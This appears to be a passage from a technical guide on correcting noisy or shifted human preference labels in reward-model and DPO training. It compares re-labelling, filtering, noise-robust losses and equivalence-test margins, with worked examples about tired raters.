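Weighting pairs by rater agreement can reduce the influence of added noise, but unanimous pairs get the most weight even if the raters agree only because they share the same strain. Reducing the weight of labels known to come from tired raters is safer, though it shrinks a criterion shift without removing it. If a fifth of the labels are tired and the developer halves their weight, a 3-point shift in the average becomes 1.7 points.

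**Re-labelling a random subset.** Raters working under the target conditions can judge a random sample of the pairs again. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, describe how to combine a small trusted set with many cheaper labels. Their cheap labels come from an AI judge, but the algebra also works for labels from tired raters:

corrected loss = trusted loss on the subset + k × (old loss on the other pairs − old loss on the subset)

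The two old losses have the same expected value because the subset is random, so their difference reduces noise without adding bias. The constant k depends on how closely the old and new labels agree.

The size of the re-labeled subset limits the precision of the estimate, however many old labels there are. Suppose the developer re-labels 2,000 pairs to estimate how often raters under the target conditions choose the warmer response, and both the old and new choices are close to evenly split. The new labels alone give a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Adding an unlimited number of old labels reduces it only to 2.0 points if the old and new labels disagree on 30% of pairs, or to 1.3 points if they disagree on 10%.

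Frankel and colleagues accept some bias in exchange for less variance. In this example, with only 200 new labels and a 3-point bias, their formula would remove a little under half of the bias. That minimises the average error, but it is a poor choice if the developer wants to remove that bias.

**Filtering.** *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data, which used AI judges, reward models or simple measures of data quality to flag pairs. Removing a pair when a majority of six public reward models disagreed with its label gave the highest average reward on all four datasets. The table shows the average score a separate reward model gave the trained system's responses.

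| Dataset | No cleaning | Remove flagged pairs | Reverse flagged labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Reversing the flagged labels was worse than doing nothing on three of the four datasets. When Yeh and Li read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2, they found that many had vague or empty prompts, which reversing the label cannot fix. Some flagged labels were also correct. Removing flagged pairs sometimes hurt too, slightly lowering the average reward on HelpSteer2 with three of the four other base models they tried.

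The benchmark can't show how many bad labels each method found, because the datasets have no ground truth. Filtering by reward models could also leave a criterion shift in place. Zhang and colleagues tested seven AI judges and reward models, and six chose the version with bold text 78–99% of the time. A vote among such models would tend to keep labels that favour bold text and remove those that don't.

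Filtering out raters who disagree with the majority has a similar weakness. If 70% of the pool is under strain, the filter will tend to remove the rested minority.

**Noise-robust losses.** *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO for labels that get reversed at a known rate ε. It replaces the usual loss with

[(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

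If ε is 0.1, the two multipliers are 1.125 and −0.125, and the contributions of the reversed labels cancel on average. As ε approaches 0.5, the denominator approaches zero, because the labels no longer contain any information.

A constant rate is unrealistic if raters make more mistakes on difficult pairs. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate a separate reversal rate for each pair from features such as response length. They simulated reversals in the training labels of an AI-labelled dataset and tested the trained systems on unaltered labels. With 40% of training labels reversed, their method predicted 70.8% of the test labels correctly, compared with 51.9% for ordinary DPO and 47.7% for the constant-rate correction. The simulated reversals depended on the same kinds of features that the method uses, so results with real raters could be weaker.

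This method still can't represent tired raters who favour longer responses. Its features include the average length of the two responses and the size of the difference in length, but not which response is longer. It therefore assigns the same reversal rate whether the rater chose the longer response or the shorter one, although these raters would mostly reverse choices in favour of the longer one.

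*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tests "systematic shift noise", which moves a rating one step up or down the scale with equal probability. Despite its name, this noise has no consistent direction, so robustness to it is not evidence of robustness to a criterion shift.

### Deciding whether to act

To set the margin for an equivalence test, described earlier, a developer can start from the largest acceptable change in the chat system and work backwards:

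1. Choose the limit. For example, rater state may raise the odds of a warm reply to a grieving user, relative to a cooler one, by a factor of at most 1.5.
2. Convert it to a score gap by multiplying λ by the natural logarithm of 1.5. If λ is 0.1, the gap is 0.04.
3. Convert the gap to a shift in the labels. For choices close to an even split, divide by 4, which gives 1 percentage point.
4. Divide by the fraction of labels affected, counting only prompts of this kind. If tired raters provide a fifth of them, the acceptable difference between tired and rested raters is 5 points.

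The developer then compares the audit's confidence interval with this limit:

| Interval for the difference | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| 1 to 4 points | Keep the labels, even though the difference is significant |
| 2 to 9 points | Collect more labels, or re-label a random subset |
| 7 to 13 points | Apply a remedy suited to the kind of effect, then repeat the audit |

The 5-point limit relies on the formula for an ideal system, which may overstate the effect of training. If a remedy would be expensive, the developer can first train one reward model on the labels from rested raters and another on the full dataset, then check whether they pick noticeably different replies to grieving users.
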